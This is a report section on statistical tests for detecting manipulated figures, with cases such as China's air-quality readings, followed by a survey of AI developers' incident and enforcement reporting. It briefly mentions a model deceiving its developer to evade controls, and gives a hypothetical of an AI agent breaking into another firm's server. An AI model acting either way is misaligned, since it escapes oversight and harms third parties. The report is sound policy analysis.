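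Neither experiment tested digits, but researchers have tested them in real surveys where they already knew who had cheated. In data from a large German household survey, a test based on Benford's law identified many of the known falsifiers. Another study covered 250 interviews by 13 interviewers, four of whom had invented their data. It combined a Benford test with three other signs of invention, and the most useful was how often an interviewer recorded no answer or the answer "other". People who invent interviews tend to fill in every question and avoid answers that need explaining.

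When the Benford frequencies do not suit the data, an analyst can compare each interviewer's digits with all the others'. This works if most interviewers are honest. A regulator could do the same with inspectors or plants, but would have to compare similar ones, since a plant with unusually small spills will also have unusual first digits.

### Last digits

Each digit from 0 to 9 should appear as the last digit of a precise measurement about 10% of the time, as with the minutes of patients' recorded stays. For weights recorded to a hundredth of a gram, this holds if the objects' weights differ by many grams.

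This also works for counts if they vary enough. When accidents follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 40 a month, all ten last digits are almost equally likely. With a mean of four, the last digit is usually the count itself, so about 20% of months end in 4 and only 1.3% end in 9. Percentages based on small numbers have the same problem, because a clinic with 20 patients can report only multiples of 5%.

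Suppose an auditor looks at 100 readings from a smoke monitor and finds that 20 end in zero, where 10 are expected. The chance of 20 or more zeros is about 0.002. If the auditor would have been equally suspicious of too many of any other digit, the chance of finding a surplus this large for at least one of the ten digits is closer to 0.02.

Ordinary rounding produces the same surplus of zeros. If a technician rounds just 11 of the 100 readings to the nearest ten, all 11 will end in zero, and so will about nine of the other 89. The test therefore cannot distinguish a technician who was sometimes in a hurry from one who invented readings and liked round numbers. A surplus of 7s would be hard to explain by rounding. The surplus of 360-minute stays in New Zealand's emergency departments was also more informative than a surplus of zeros, because it grew after the target began.

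DeMatteis and colleagues describe how Nate Silver, in 2009, compared the last digits of percentages published by two American polling firms, Strategic Vision and Quinnipiac. At Quinnipiac, the number of 2s was 2.4 standard deviations from what an even distribution would give, which is unremarkable for the most unusual of ten digits. At Strategic Vision, the number of 1s was 5.7 standard deviations away, and large digits were more common than small ones. Silver argued that an ordinary process was unlikely to have produced Strategic Vision's figures.

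Chance is a poor explanation for a gap of 5.7 standard deviations, but the last digits of poll results need not be evenly distributed. A firm that polls many close races will publish many figures between 46% and 49%, all with large last digits. Quinnipiac was a helpful comparison because it did similar work, although the two firms did not cover exactly the same places. A stricter comparison would use polls of the same races.

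### Repeated values

A person who copies old readings or keeps returning to favourite numbers may repeat entire values too often. Simonsohn (2019), in *Number-Bunching* on the research blog Data Colada, set out a test for this and applied it to a study of how to encourage workers in Chinese factories to use more hand sanitiser. The data recorded daily use in hundredths of a gram, which gives 8,000 possible values between 20 and 100 grams, yet several values appeared eight times.

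The test first measures how much repetition there is. For each observation, the analyst counts how often its value appears in the data, and then averages these counts. In the set 11, 15, 15, the counts are 1, 2 and 2, so the average is 1.67. If value i appears fᵢ times, the formula is

average frequency = Σfᵢ² / Σfᵢ

Some values will repeat by chance, and no standard table gives the number to expect, so Simonsohn obtained it by simulation. He split each weight into whole grams and a decimal part, then shuffled the decimal parts among the observations, so that 61.27 and 38.04 might become 61.04 and 38.27. He repeated the shuffle thousands of times and calculated the average frequency each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with at least as much repetition as the real data.

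In one of the two experiments Simonsohn tested, shuffling produced that much repetition about 23 times in 10,000. In the other, the estimated probability was less than one in a million. He also tried the method on two data sets he had no reason to suspect, one of real weights from a biology study and one simulated, and it flagged neither.

Rounding is a less likely explanation here than in a test of last digits. The shuffle keeps every .00 and .50, so the simulated data contain as many rounded decimals as the real data. Rounding could still contribute to the repetition if someone rounded only certain weights, such as those near 50 grams. But the most common values included unrounded ones such as 53.29, and the repetition was even more surprising when Simonsohn removed the rounded numbers.

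The shuffle assumes that any decimal can go with any number of grams. In one experiment, heavier weights tended to have slightly lower decimals, which breaks this assumption. Simonsohn therefore repeated the test on weights between 45 and 75 grams, where he found no such relationship, and there was still far too much repetition.

He also found that the same decimals were common in both experiments, with a correlation of 0.54 between their frequencies. The experiments took place three years apart, in different factories, with different scales and different people doing the weighing, so a quirk of one scale could not easily explain this. After seeing a draft of the analysis and consulting statisticians, the study's first two authors asked the journal to retract it.

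This version of the test needs measurements that are more precise than anyone has a practical use for, such as smoke readings recorded to a hundredth of a milligram. It cannot work on monthly accident counts, which have no decimals to shuffle, or on ratings from one to five, which repeat constantly even in honest surveys. If an auditor had copied last year's smoke readings instead of visiting the plant, the repeated values could reveal it even if every reading was well below the legal limit and its first and last digits looked normal.

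## How often are these signatures right, and can they be evaded?

When an organisation's figures show a suspicious pattern, the probability that it gamed them depends on how common gaming is, as well as on the test's false alarm rate and power.

In an invented example, a regulator tests 100 organisations, 10 of which game their figures. The test has 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, so on average it flags 8 of the 10 gaming organisations and 4.5 of the 90 honest ones. About 64% of the flags are correct. If only 2 of the 100 are gaming, the test flags 1.6 of them and 4.9 honest organisations, and about 25% of the flags are correct. In general, the share of correct flags is

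gP / [gP + (1 − g)F]

where g is the share of organisations that game, P is the power and F is the false alarm rate. If P and F are equal, as critics of Benford's law claimed in the dispute over elections, the formula reduces to g, and a flag adds no information.

When gaming is rare, cutting false alarms improves the accuracy of flags more than catching every offender does. With two gaming organisations, only 29% of flags would be correct even if the test caught both. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% would raise the share of correct flags to about 53%, even though the stricter threshold would typically reduce the test's power from 80% to about 56%.

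The regulator does not know in advance what share of organisations are gaming (g), but can estimate it from the number of flags. If the test flags 80% of organisations that game, 5% of those that don't, and 12.5% overall, the estimate of g is (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 10%. This requires reliable figures for power and false alarms, and it counts honest quirks in the data as gaming if they trigger extra flags.

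### Three thousand tests

A regulator that runs many tests will get many false alarms. If it runs 5 tests a month on each of 50 organisations, it runs 3,000 tests a year. With a 5% false alarm rate per test, that produces about 150 false alarms a year even if every organisation is honest. An honest organisation faces 60 tests a year and, if the tests are independent, has a 95% chance of failing at least one.

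The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The regulator then flags a result only if its p-value is below 0.0000167, and the chance of any false alarm in the year is at most 5%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the flags, for example to 10%. The regulator ranks the 3,000 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k whose p-value is no more than 10% × k/3,000. It then flags that result and every result with a smaller p-value. The 10% limit holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent in certain ways.

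Both corrections reduce power. The table shows roughly what to expect if 300 of the 3,000 tests involve gamed data and each has 80% power before correction.

| Rule | Flags on gamed data (of 300) | Flags on honest data (of 2,700) |
|---|---|---|
| p-value below 5% | 240 | 135 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% | 140 | 14 |
| Bonferroni | 14 | Almost none |

Running fewer tests is often better than correcting for many. If an organisation games its figures in the same way every month, a single test on the whole year has far more power than 12 monthly tests. But if it cheated only in December, the other 11 months dilute the evidence, and a test that would have 80% power on December's data alone has about 18% on the full year's.

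Unreported tests count too. An analyst who tries five ways of grouping the data and publishes the most suspicious result has run five tests.

### Chinese air quality before and after automation

Measuring how often a signature is right in practice requires finding out whether the organisations it flagged were gaming their figures. China's air-quality reports come fairly close to allowing this, because many cities reported their own readings for years and then switched to an automatic system.

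China defined a "blue-sky day" as one on which a city's air pollution index was 100 or lower. From 2006 to 2010, a city with automatic monitoring equipment earned the full 20 points for air quality in a national assessment if more than 85% of its days qualified. PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) caused about 74% of the days that failed.

Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, used confidential daily readings from 113 cities between 2001 and 2010. They applied McCrary's density test to each pollutant's concentration instead of the index, because the formula that converts concentrations into the index changes slope at certain levels. Those changes can create a jump in the density of index values even when the data are honest.

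The test found a break in PM10 at the blue-sky limit in 61 cities and none in 50. Chance should produce only five or six breaks. When Ghanem and Zhang reran the test at artificial limits, the breaks almost disappeared, which suggests that the test was not simply prone to false alarms. But it also flagged 26 cities for their sulphur dioxide readings, which they had little reason to alter because sulphur dioxide caused only 9% of failed days. Either some cities lowered those readings too, or some of the breaks had innocent causes.

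*Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* also reports a discontinuity in the public index, using data from 37 large cities. A later study, *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020), estimates that 4% to 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year were manipulated.

Some cities closed factories temporarily to meet their targets, but Ghanem and Zhang argue that daily pollution is too random for this to cause a sharp break. They still call such a break only a "red flag".

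Local environmental bureaus at first collected the readings from monitoring stations and submitted them without outside validation. The government later connected the stations to a system that sent readings to the central authorities in real time. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied 654 stations in 123 cities that had to automate by January 2013 or January 2014. They compared each station's reports just before and after its city automated, allowing for trends, season and weather.

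Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or about 35% of the average level after automation. Satellite measurements of particles in the air did not jump, and the weather did not change abruptly. The equipment and method for measuring PM10 had not changed. Reported levels also stayed higher over the following year than those from cities that had not yet automated.

The jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that automated exactly on their deadline. These cities were less likely to have picked a convenient date, such as the start of a cleaner season, to hide earlier underreporting. Greenstone and colleagues also found that the new system's stricter data rule, which required 20 hours of valid PM10 data a day instead of 12, could not account for the jump.

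### What automation proved

The jump is strong evidence that the old system made the air look cleaner than it was, because carelessness alone should have produced errors in both directions. But the jump cannot show how the readings became too low. Local officials might have entered false numbers, or they might have used the 12-hour rule to discard the most polluted hours and blamed faulty equipment.

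It also provides little direct evidence about the years that Ghanem and Zhang studied, which ended before automation. Greenstone and colleagues used the relationship between PM10, satellite readings and weather after automation to estimate pollution before it, and concluded that the true average was 29% above the reported one. That estimate assumes the relationship had not changed.

The jump also doesn't confirm that the density test picked out the right cities. Greenstone and colleagues could estimate a separate jump for 74 cities, and 33 had a statistically significant increase. Underreporting was more common in poorer cities, whereas in the earlier study richer cities tended to have stronger evidence of a break. The two studies cover different years and measure different things, but this contrast is a reason to doubt that they would rank cities in the same order. Directly comparing the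 density test's result for each of the 61 flagged cities with that city's jump at automation would be a better check on the test.

The size of the jump suggests that much of the gaming involved readings that were not near the blue-sky limit. If a city lowers its reading by 20 micrograms on one day in ten, its average falls by only 2. A city that subtracts 35 micrograms every day lowers its average by 35 but creates no break at the limit, as Ghanem and Zhang warn. The density test therefore gave good reason to suspect the data as a whole, but it could not measure the size of the problem.

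### Gaming that leaves no odd shape

The dispersion statistic also misses accidents that staff omit at random, and the variance shows why. Suppose a plant has a Poisson number of accidents with a mean of 40 a month, and staff leave out each accident with a probability of 30%. The reported mean is 28. The variance has two parts, one from the chance decision to omit each accident and one from the true number of accidents:

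0.7 × 0.3 × 40 + 0.7² × 40 = 8.4 + 19.6 = 28

If staff leave out 30% of accidents at random, the variance of the monthly counts still equals the mean, as it would at a plant that averaged 28 accidents a month and reported them all. If they leave out exactly 30% every month, the ratio of variance to mean falls to 0.7. Even then, a test on a year of monthly counts with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the omissions only about one time in six.

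An organisation can also avoid finding problems. If a plant cancels half its inspections at random, it will find about half as many faults, and the remaining reports will show the usual patterns of sizes, dates and digits. To detect this, an analyst needs a record of how many inspections the plant carried out.

When an air monitor follows a known schedule, a missing reading leaves a visible gap. Accident reports have no such schedule, so a month without accidents looks the same as a month when nobody recorded them. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether American monitors tended to be off on days when local governments had issued pollution alerts. They began with a Jersey City monitor that people suspected officials had deliberately shut down during a traffic jam in 2013, and found that it took 33% fewer samples on alert days. They then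 tested more than 1,300 monitors, using methods designed for large numbers of tests, and found clusters of similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas.

Automatic recording does not help if someone tampers with what the machine measures. According to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017), police arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an for sabotage that included stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors. If the yarn blocked 30% of the particles, every reading would be 30% lower, but the readings would still have a smooth distribution and natural-looking digits, and the central government would still receive them in real time.

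In late 2016, China transferred about 1,500 monitoring stations from local governments to six outside firms. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that local governments then bought more services from the firm that ran their stations. According to Yang's (2026) conference slides discussing the paper, ground readings fell after these contracts but satellite readings did not. Finding this discrepancy required comparing the ground readings with an outside measurement.

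Yang points out that such a gap can also appear when a city moves its pollution from next to a station to a few kilometres away, because the satellite data have a resolution of 10 kilometres and could miss the move. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, found that pollution fell by 3.2% near automated monitors compared with places farther away. Some officials therefore probably focused on cleaning the air near the monitors, which makes the readings accurate but unrepresentative of the city.

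### People who know the test

Someone who knows how a test works can avoid the values it looks for. If a health ministry routinely checks how many emergency stays have a recorded length ending in zero, staff can enter 357 minutes instead of 360. A clean result then shows only that nobody gamed the figures in the way the test detects.

Banks face a related problem when they review transactions above certain amounts to detect money laundering. They keep the thresholds secret because criminals who knew them could split large payments to stay below them. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025), in *Searching for Smurfs*, looked for signs that criminals knew the thresholds at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. They used a version of the excess-mass estimator that adds the excess of transactions just below each threshold to the shortage above it.

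The method was first tried on simulated payments. In a set of 250,000, all three versions of the test detected the replacement of 1,247 large payments with 2,807 smaller ones. When only 249 payments were replaced, two versions detected the change. In a set of 50,000, none detected the replacement of 49 payments.

The bank's real data from 2019 showed no sign of splitting. Jensen and colleagues also compared payments from the month before the bank dropped one of its thresholds with payments from the same period a year later. If criminals had been avoiding the threshold, the distribution should have changed, but there was no significant difference (p = 0.26). Comparisons over more than two months did show a difference, which Jensen and colleagues attribute to the Covid lockdown.

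This is reasonable evidence that criminals were not widely exploiting the thresholds, but it depends on how criminals who knew the thresholds would behave. The simulations measured the test's power only against criminals who chose amounts between roughly half the threshold and the threshold itself. If real criminals preferred much smaller payments, the excess would have fallen outside the range the test covered.

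However, avoiding one signature can leave another. Ambulance staff could avoid a spike just below an eight-minute limit by spreading false response times evenly between four and eight minutes. There would still be too few calls just above the limit if most of the altered calls came from there. To avoid that shortage too, staff would have to alter calls with much longer delays, for example by changing 14 minutes to 6. A change that large is easier to disprove with a caller's phone record or a hospital's arrival log.

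### Data invented by language models

Inventing a whole data set used to be difficult because many variables had to fit together. *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, a blog post, argued that faking credible clinical trial data was much more complicated than a news report in *Nature* had suggested, but later work has weakened that argument.

In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (2025), Taloni, Coco and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to invent patient data for three fictional studies of eye treatments. Of 304 forensic tests on 12 data sets, 103 found signs of fabrication. Some patients' names did not match their gender, first visits fell on weekends, and the last digits of some variables repeated too often. Variables that should have been related had almost no correlation.

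Taloni and colleagues then wrote detailed instructions to avoid these faults and produced 12 new data sets. These failed only 14 of 304 tests, and four of the data sets passed as authentic. If every test had a 5% false alarm rate, authentic data would fail about 15. The comparison is rough because authentic data should hardly ever fail some checks, such as whether a patient's age matches the date of birth.

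A detector can also become outdated without deliberate evasion. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) describes a detector trained to recognise invented tables of results in research papers about language processing. It measures how predictable a table's numbers are compared with its headings, and looks for repeated values and columns that are too neatly ordered. At a false alarm rate of about 5%, it caught 93% of papers invented by GPT-4o, but only 22% of those invented by the newer GPT-5.2.

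If 10% of papers were fabricated, about two thirds of the detector's flags would be correct for GPT-4o, but less than a third for GPT-5.2. Huang and colleagues recommend using the detector only to choose papers to review by hand.

Neither study tested safety indicators, but a table of monthly accident counts is much simpler than a clinical data set. A spreadsheet can generate Poisson numbers with a plausible mean, and the dispersion statistic cannot detect them. Accidents are harder to fake when each one needs a date, a place, an injured person and a matching hospital record.

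### From a flag to an inspection

A second test helps most when its false positives have different honest causes from those of the first. Among the 100 organisations in the first example, 10 were gaming, and the first test flagged 8 of them and 4.5 honest ones. An independent second test with the same accuracy would flag 6.4 of those 8 and 0.2 of those 4.5, so 97% of the organisations that failed both tests would be gaming. But if both tests react to rounding, half of the honest organisations that failed the first might also fail the second, and the share would be 74%. A density test at a round number is therefore better paired with a comparison with hospital records than with a last-digit test. In either case, requiring an organisation to fail both tests misses 3.6 of the 10 gaming organisations, compared with 2 for the first test alone.

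Before seeing the test data, the analyst should write down a prediction that specifies the indicator, the limit, the direction of the expected break and the p-value threshold for a flag. An analyst who has already seen last year's data can use it to form the prediction, then test the prediction on this year's data.

A pattern that arose by chance is unlikely to recur in new data, but a clerk who rounds figures will do so again next year. The prediction should therefore also state where no break should appear. For example, an analyst might predict a break at the blue-sky limit for PM10, but none at artificial limits or for a pollutant that does not affect the score. Rounding or a faulty instrument would be less likely than gaming to produce that combination.

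A flag that survives these checks justifies an inspection, but not a penalty. The regulator should secure the original records before announcing the inspection, since staff might alter or discard them. Inspectors should compare individual entries with evidence that the organisation did not produce, as the Gujarat backchecks did. They should not know which entries or organisations the tests flagged.

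The regulator should also inspect a random sample of the organisations that passed. Inspecting only those that failed can show how many flags were correct, but not how many offenders the tests missed. Finding no offenders in a small sample is only weak evidence that the tests missed none. In the first example, about 88 organisations passed, including 2 that were gaming their figures, and a random sample of 10 would include at least one of those 2 only about 22% of the time.

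## Which safety figures do AI developers report?

A regulator running these tests on AI developers would have little data. Developers choose most of the definitions themselves, and the incident reports that some laws now require are largely confidential. According to Mountain View Voice, Rishi Bommasani's research group studied 13 companies and found that only three regularly produced incident reports.

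The available figures fall into four groups. Laws in California, the European Union and New York require reports of serious incidents. Developers also publish enforcement counts, such as how many accounts they banned. When they release a major model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model and its safety tests and may include a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests the model declined. Finally, developers declare whether a model is above or below a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have promised stronger protections.

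The table shows the position in October 2026. It leaves out crash reports from automated vehicles, which come under separate rules.

| Figure | Who reports it | Unit and period | Public data points | Target or cutoff | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incidents, California | Frontier developers | Incidents, in a yearly state report | None until the first report, due from January 2027 | Legal definition; 15 days or 24 hours | Office of Emergency Services |
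| Serious incidents, EU | Providers of the riskiest general-purpose models | One file per incident | Files go to the regulator | Legal definition; 2 to 15 days | AI Office |
| Critical safety incidents, New York | Frontier developers | Incidents, in a yearly state report | None until 2028 | Legal definition; 72 or 24 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| Internal-use risk summaries, California | Large frontier developers | Usually one every three months | None (confidential) | Developer's own criteria | Office of Emergency Services |
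| Bans, appeals and overturned bans | Anthropic | Accounts and appeals per half-year | Four | None | No named outside body |
| Child-safety reports | Anthropic, OpenAI | Reports or pieces of content per half-year | Anthropic four, OpenAI at least three | Legal duty to report | A US clearing house receives them |
| EU content moderation figures | Anthropic, OpenAI | Mostly yearly | Anthropic one report, OpenAI two | None | EU and national regulators |
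| Safety test scores | Developers that publish system cards | Often percentages, per model | One set per model | Developer's own release criteria | Outside evaluators, if the developer involves them |
| Threshold declarations | Large frontier developers | Above or below, per model and risk | One per model and risk | Developer's own threshold | Outside evaluators, if the developer involves them |

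### California's incident reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

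- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

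A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

These cutoffs are high. For example, an AI agent might break into another company's server during a test and copy its files, causing $2 million in damage but no injuries, without trying to deceive its developer. The developer would probably not have to report this to California, although the server's owner would consider it serious. The same would be true if someone stole a frontier model's weights and no injury followed.

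The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It may amend its report if it learns more.

The reporting form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The act does not require the date of discovery, although the 15-day deadline runs from that date. Unless the office asks for it separately, nobody can tell from the form whether a report was on time. Everhart and colleagues wanted American regulators to close the same gap in reports on medical devices.

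### What California will publish

The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential portal where developers file these reports and the summaries of risks from internal use. The public can also report incidents there. The state may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

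From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed since its previous report, whenever they happened. A rise in the number of incidents could therefore mean only that officials had worked through a backlog. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, so how many public reports it reviews could also change the total.

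California may also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that it considers equivalent or stricter, even if that rule does not require reports to the state. If developers switched to such a rule, the state's count could fall while the number of incidents stayed the same.

A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue threshold for counting as large. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they have the same duty to report. The fine may therefore matter less to a developer than the publicity or regulatory attention that a report could bring. The published figures will be anonymous, so they put little direct pressure on any one company's reputation. The pressure to avoid a report applies earlier, when the developer decides whether an event meets the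 definition of an incident.

### The EU and New York

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, to report to the AI Office. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers only Article 73, so analysts should not use it to interpret reports about general-purpose models.

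The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details for these models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the law. The obligations began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the following as reportable: serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to a person's health, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. A provider must report an infrastructure disruption within two days of learning that its model caused it or is "reasonably suspected" of having done so. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches,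 which might cover the invented break-in.

Other deadlines run up to 15 days, depending on severity. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the provider then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must include a timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. This detail would make them much more useful to an auditor than California's short form, but they go to the authorities.

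Companies may fear that reporting an incident will look like admitting wrongdoing. The Commission states that it is not an admission, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which doubts whether this will hold in practice. The Commission also wants providers to keep records before anything goes wrong, act legal explains, because the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a provider learns of an incident. American air traffic auditors had this problem with radar data that no longer existed.

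New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that amendments brought it closer to California's law, including in some key definitions, but that its 72-hour reporting deadline differs markedly. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury have the same 24-hour deadline as in California. The Department of Financial Services may share reports with other public bodies, including the attorney general, and must produce a yearly report from January 2028. The reporting form's contents, as listed by IRMI, are the same as California's and also lack a discovery date.

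New York's 72-hour deadline is less strict than it looks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which the governor said that the 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. If engineers noticed damage on 1 March and the company's lawyers concluded on 20 March that it was a critical safety incident, New York's deadline would be 23 March. California's would be 16 March if noticing the damage counts as discovering the incident, but 4 April if discovery also requires the legal conclusion. The EU's two-day limit for infrastructure could expire on 3 March, because reasonable suspicion is enough to start the clock.

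A developer that wants more time therefore has a reason to delay its conclusion. But a careful investigation also takes time, and a developer that reports every suspicion will file many reports it later has to withdraw.

### Outside counts of incidents

Until the official totals appear, the public has to rely mainly on developers' own announcements and outside counts. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) cite the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They consider these numbers severe underestimates, which they blame on companies' commercial incentives and the high reporting thresholds in laws such as California's.

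An undercount is plausible, but Williams and Scurrell do not estimate its size. California's law did not exist in 2023 or 2024, so its thresholds cannot explain incidents missing from those years. The increase of about 55% a year could reflect more harm, more people using AI, or more attention from journalists. Williams and Scurrell's examples of harm range from deepfake fraud to a voice assistant's dangerous advice to a child, so most would not have been critical safety incidents under California's definition.

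A product with ten times as many users should cause more incidents even if it is equally safe, so incident counts need to be compared with usage. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) create one index of incidents and another of usage to plot the ratio of the two. They also want insurers to build a shared incident database and governments to require disclosure of severe incidents, as American securities rules do for cyberattacks.

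### Anthropic's half-yearly series

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published enforcement figures for four half-years, first in *Platform Security* (2025), then in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the January and July editions of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The child-safety figures are the number of reports made to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house that passes them to the police.

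| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned bans | Overturned bans as a share of appeals | Reported to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 421 pieces of content |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 613 pieces of content |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 5,005 pieces of content |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 15,079 reports |

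The first two editions mentioned bans only for violations of the Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with the models. The January 2026 edition added violations of the terms of service and of the policy on which countries Anthropic serves. If Anthropic only then started counting bans on these grounds, the definition widened just as the total doubled. But the company may have always counted such bans and only improved the description.

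The wording did not change again before the total rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, so this second increase needs another explanation, possibly more users, better detection, or a wave of fake accounts. One person can also open many accounts, so the 11.4 million bans may represent a smaller number of people.

Meanwhile, the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes when it banned so many accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse a decision. The published totals don't show which explanation is right. They also reveal little about most of the bans, because there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100. If the company had an outsider review a random sample of all bans, appealed or not, it could estimate how many were wrong.

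It is unclear whether a company has more incentive to report many bans or few. A high number may mean that the company is vigilant or that many people misuse its products. The incentive to report few overturned bans is clearer, since a low number suggests fewer mistakes. Anthropic also decides the appeals itself.

### Changes in the child-safety figures

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic changed how it found child sexual abuse material. The earlier editions described hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file with fingerprints of known material. The January 2026 edition also described classifiers, programs that can recognise material nobody has catalogued. In the same half-year, the number of pieces of such material rose from 613 to 5,005.

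The July 2026 edition switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports, so the rise from 5,005 to 15,079 does not mean that the amount tripled. In that edition, Anthropic also divided the total into categories for the first time, listing 12,614 reports from hash matching (84% of the total), 2,018 from the new classifier, and 193 for other exploitation, such as grooming. If the proportions were similar in late 2025, the classifier accounted for only a small part of the earlier jump, and most of it came from more uploads or wider use of hash matching.

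The three categories add up to 14,825, which is 254 (1.7%) fewer than the stated total. Anthropic does not explain the difference, but some of the missing reports may not belong to any listed category.

### OpenAI's child-safety series

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes figures in both units. The 2024 figures come from TechStory, and the later ones come from OpenAI and its *Trust & transparency*.

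| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.43 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 0.99 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.00 |

From 2024 to 2025, the number of reports grew 79-fold, but the number of pieces of content grew only 23-fold. Much of the apparent growth in reports therefore came from each report containing less content. OpenAI may have begun filing a separate report for each image or reporting a different kind of case. According to TechStory, a company spokesperson attributed the rise partly to investments in the second half of 2024. From 2025 to 2026, both counts rose by 69%, so the choice of unit did not affect the growth rate.

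Neither count gives the number of offenders or of different images. OpenAI says that it may send several reports about the same user or file, and that it counts a file again if it finds it in another account. The reports also include supplements with more information about severe cases.

OpenAI filed 8.4 times as many reports as Anthropic in the first half of 2026. The companies have different numbers of users and may divide cases into reports differently, so this gap is not evidence that ChatGPT is less safe.

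Companies have a legal duty to report child sexual abuse material, so a very low number could raise suspicion, while a very high one could damage their reputation. NCMEC can compare a developer's published total with the reports it received, which makes this figure easier to check than the number of bans. But the figure excludes material the developer never found. Some reports also lack detail. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* notes that more than 133,000 reports in its 2025 data indicated a link to generative AI without enough information to determine how it was used.

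Both companies also report on content moderation in the EU under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI describes its data as machine-readable, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* uses templates the rules prescribe. Fixed templates make it harder to change categories from one report to the next, but these reports cover only certain services in the EU. Anthropic's first report covers May to December 2025.

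### Test scores in system cards

California's act requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The developer must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can publish all of this in a system card. The act does not prescribe a test, a unit or a passing score. The developer may redact trade secrets or security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can do so safely, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

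Changing the test set can make refusal rates impossible to compare. In a hypothetical example, a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests, or 95%. For the next system card, the developer replaces 400 easy requests, all of which the model refused, with 400 harder ones. The same model refuses 320 of these, so its score falls to 87%. Replacing hard requests with easy ones would raise the score just as misleadingly. Developers have good reason to update their tests, since a set that every model passes no longer measures much. They can keep scores comparable by also running the previous model on the new requests.

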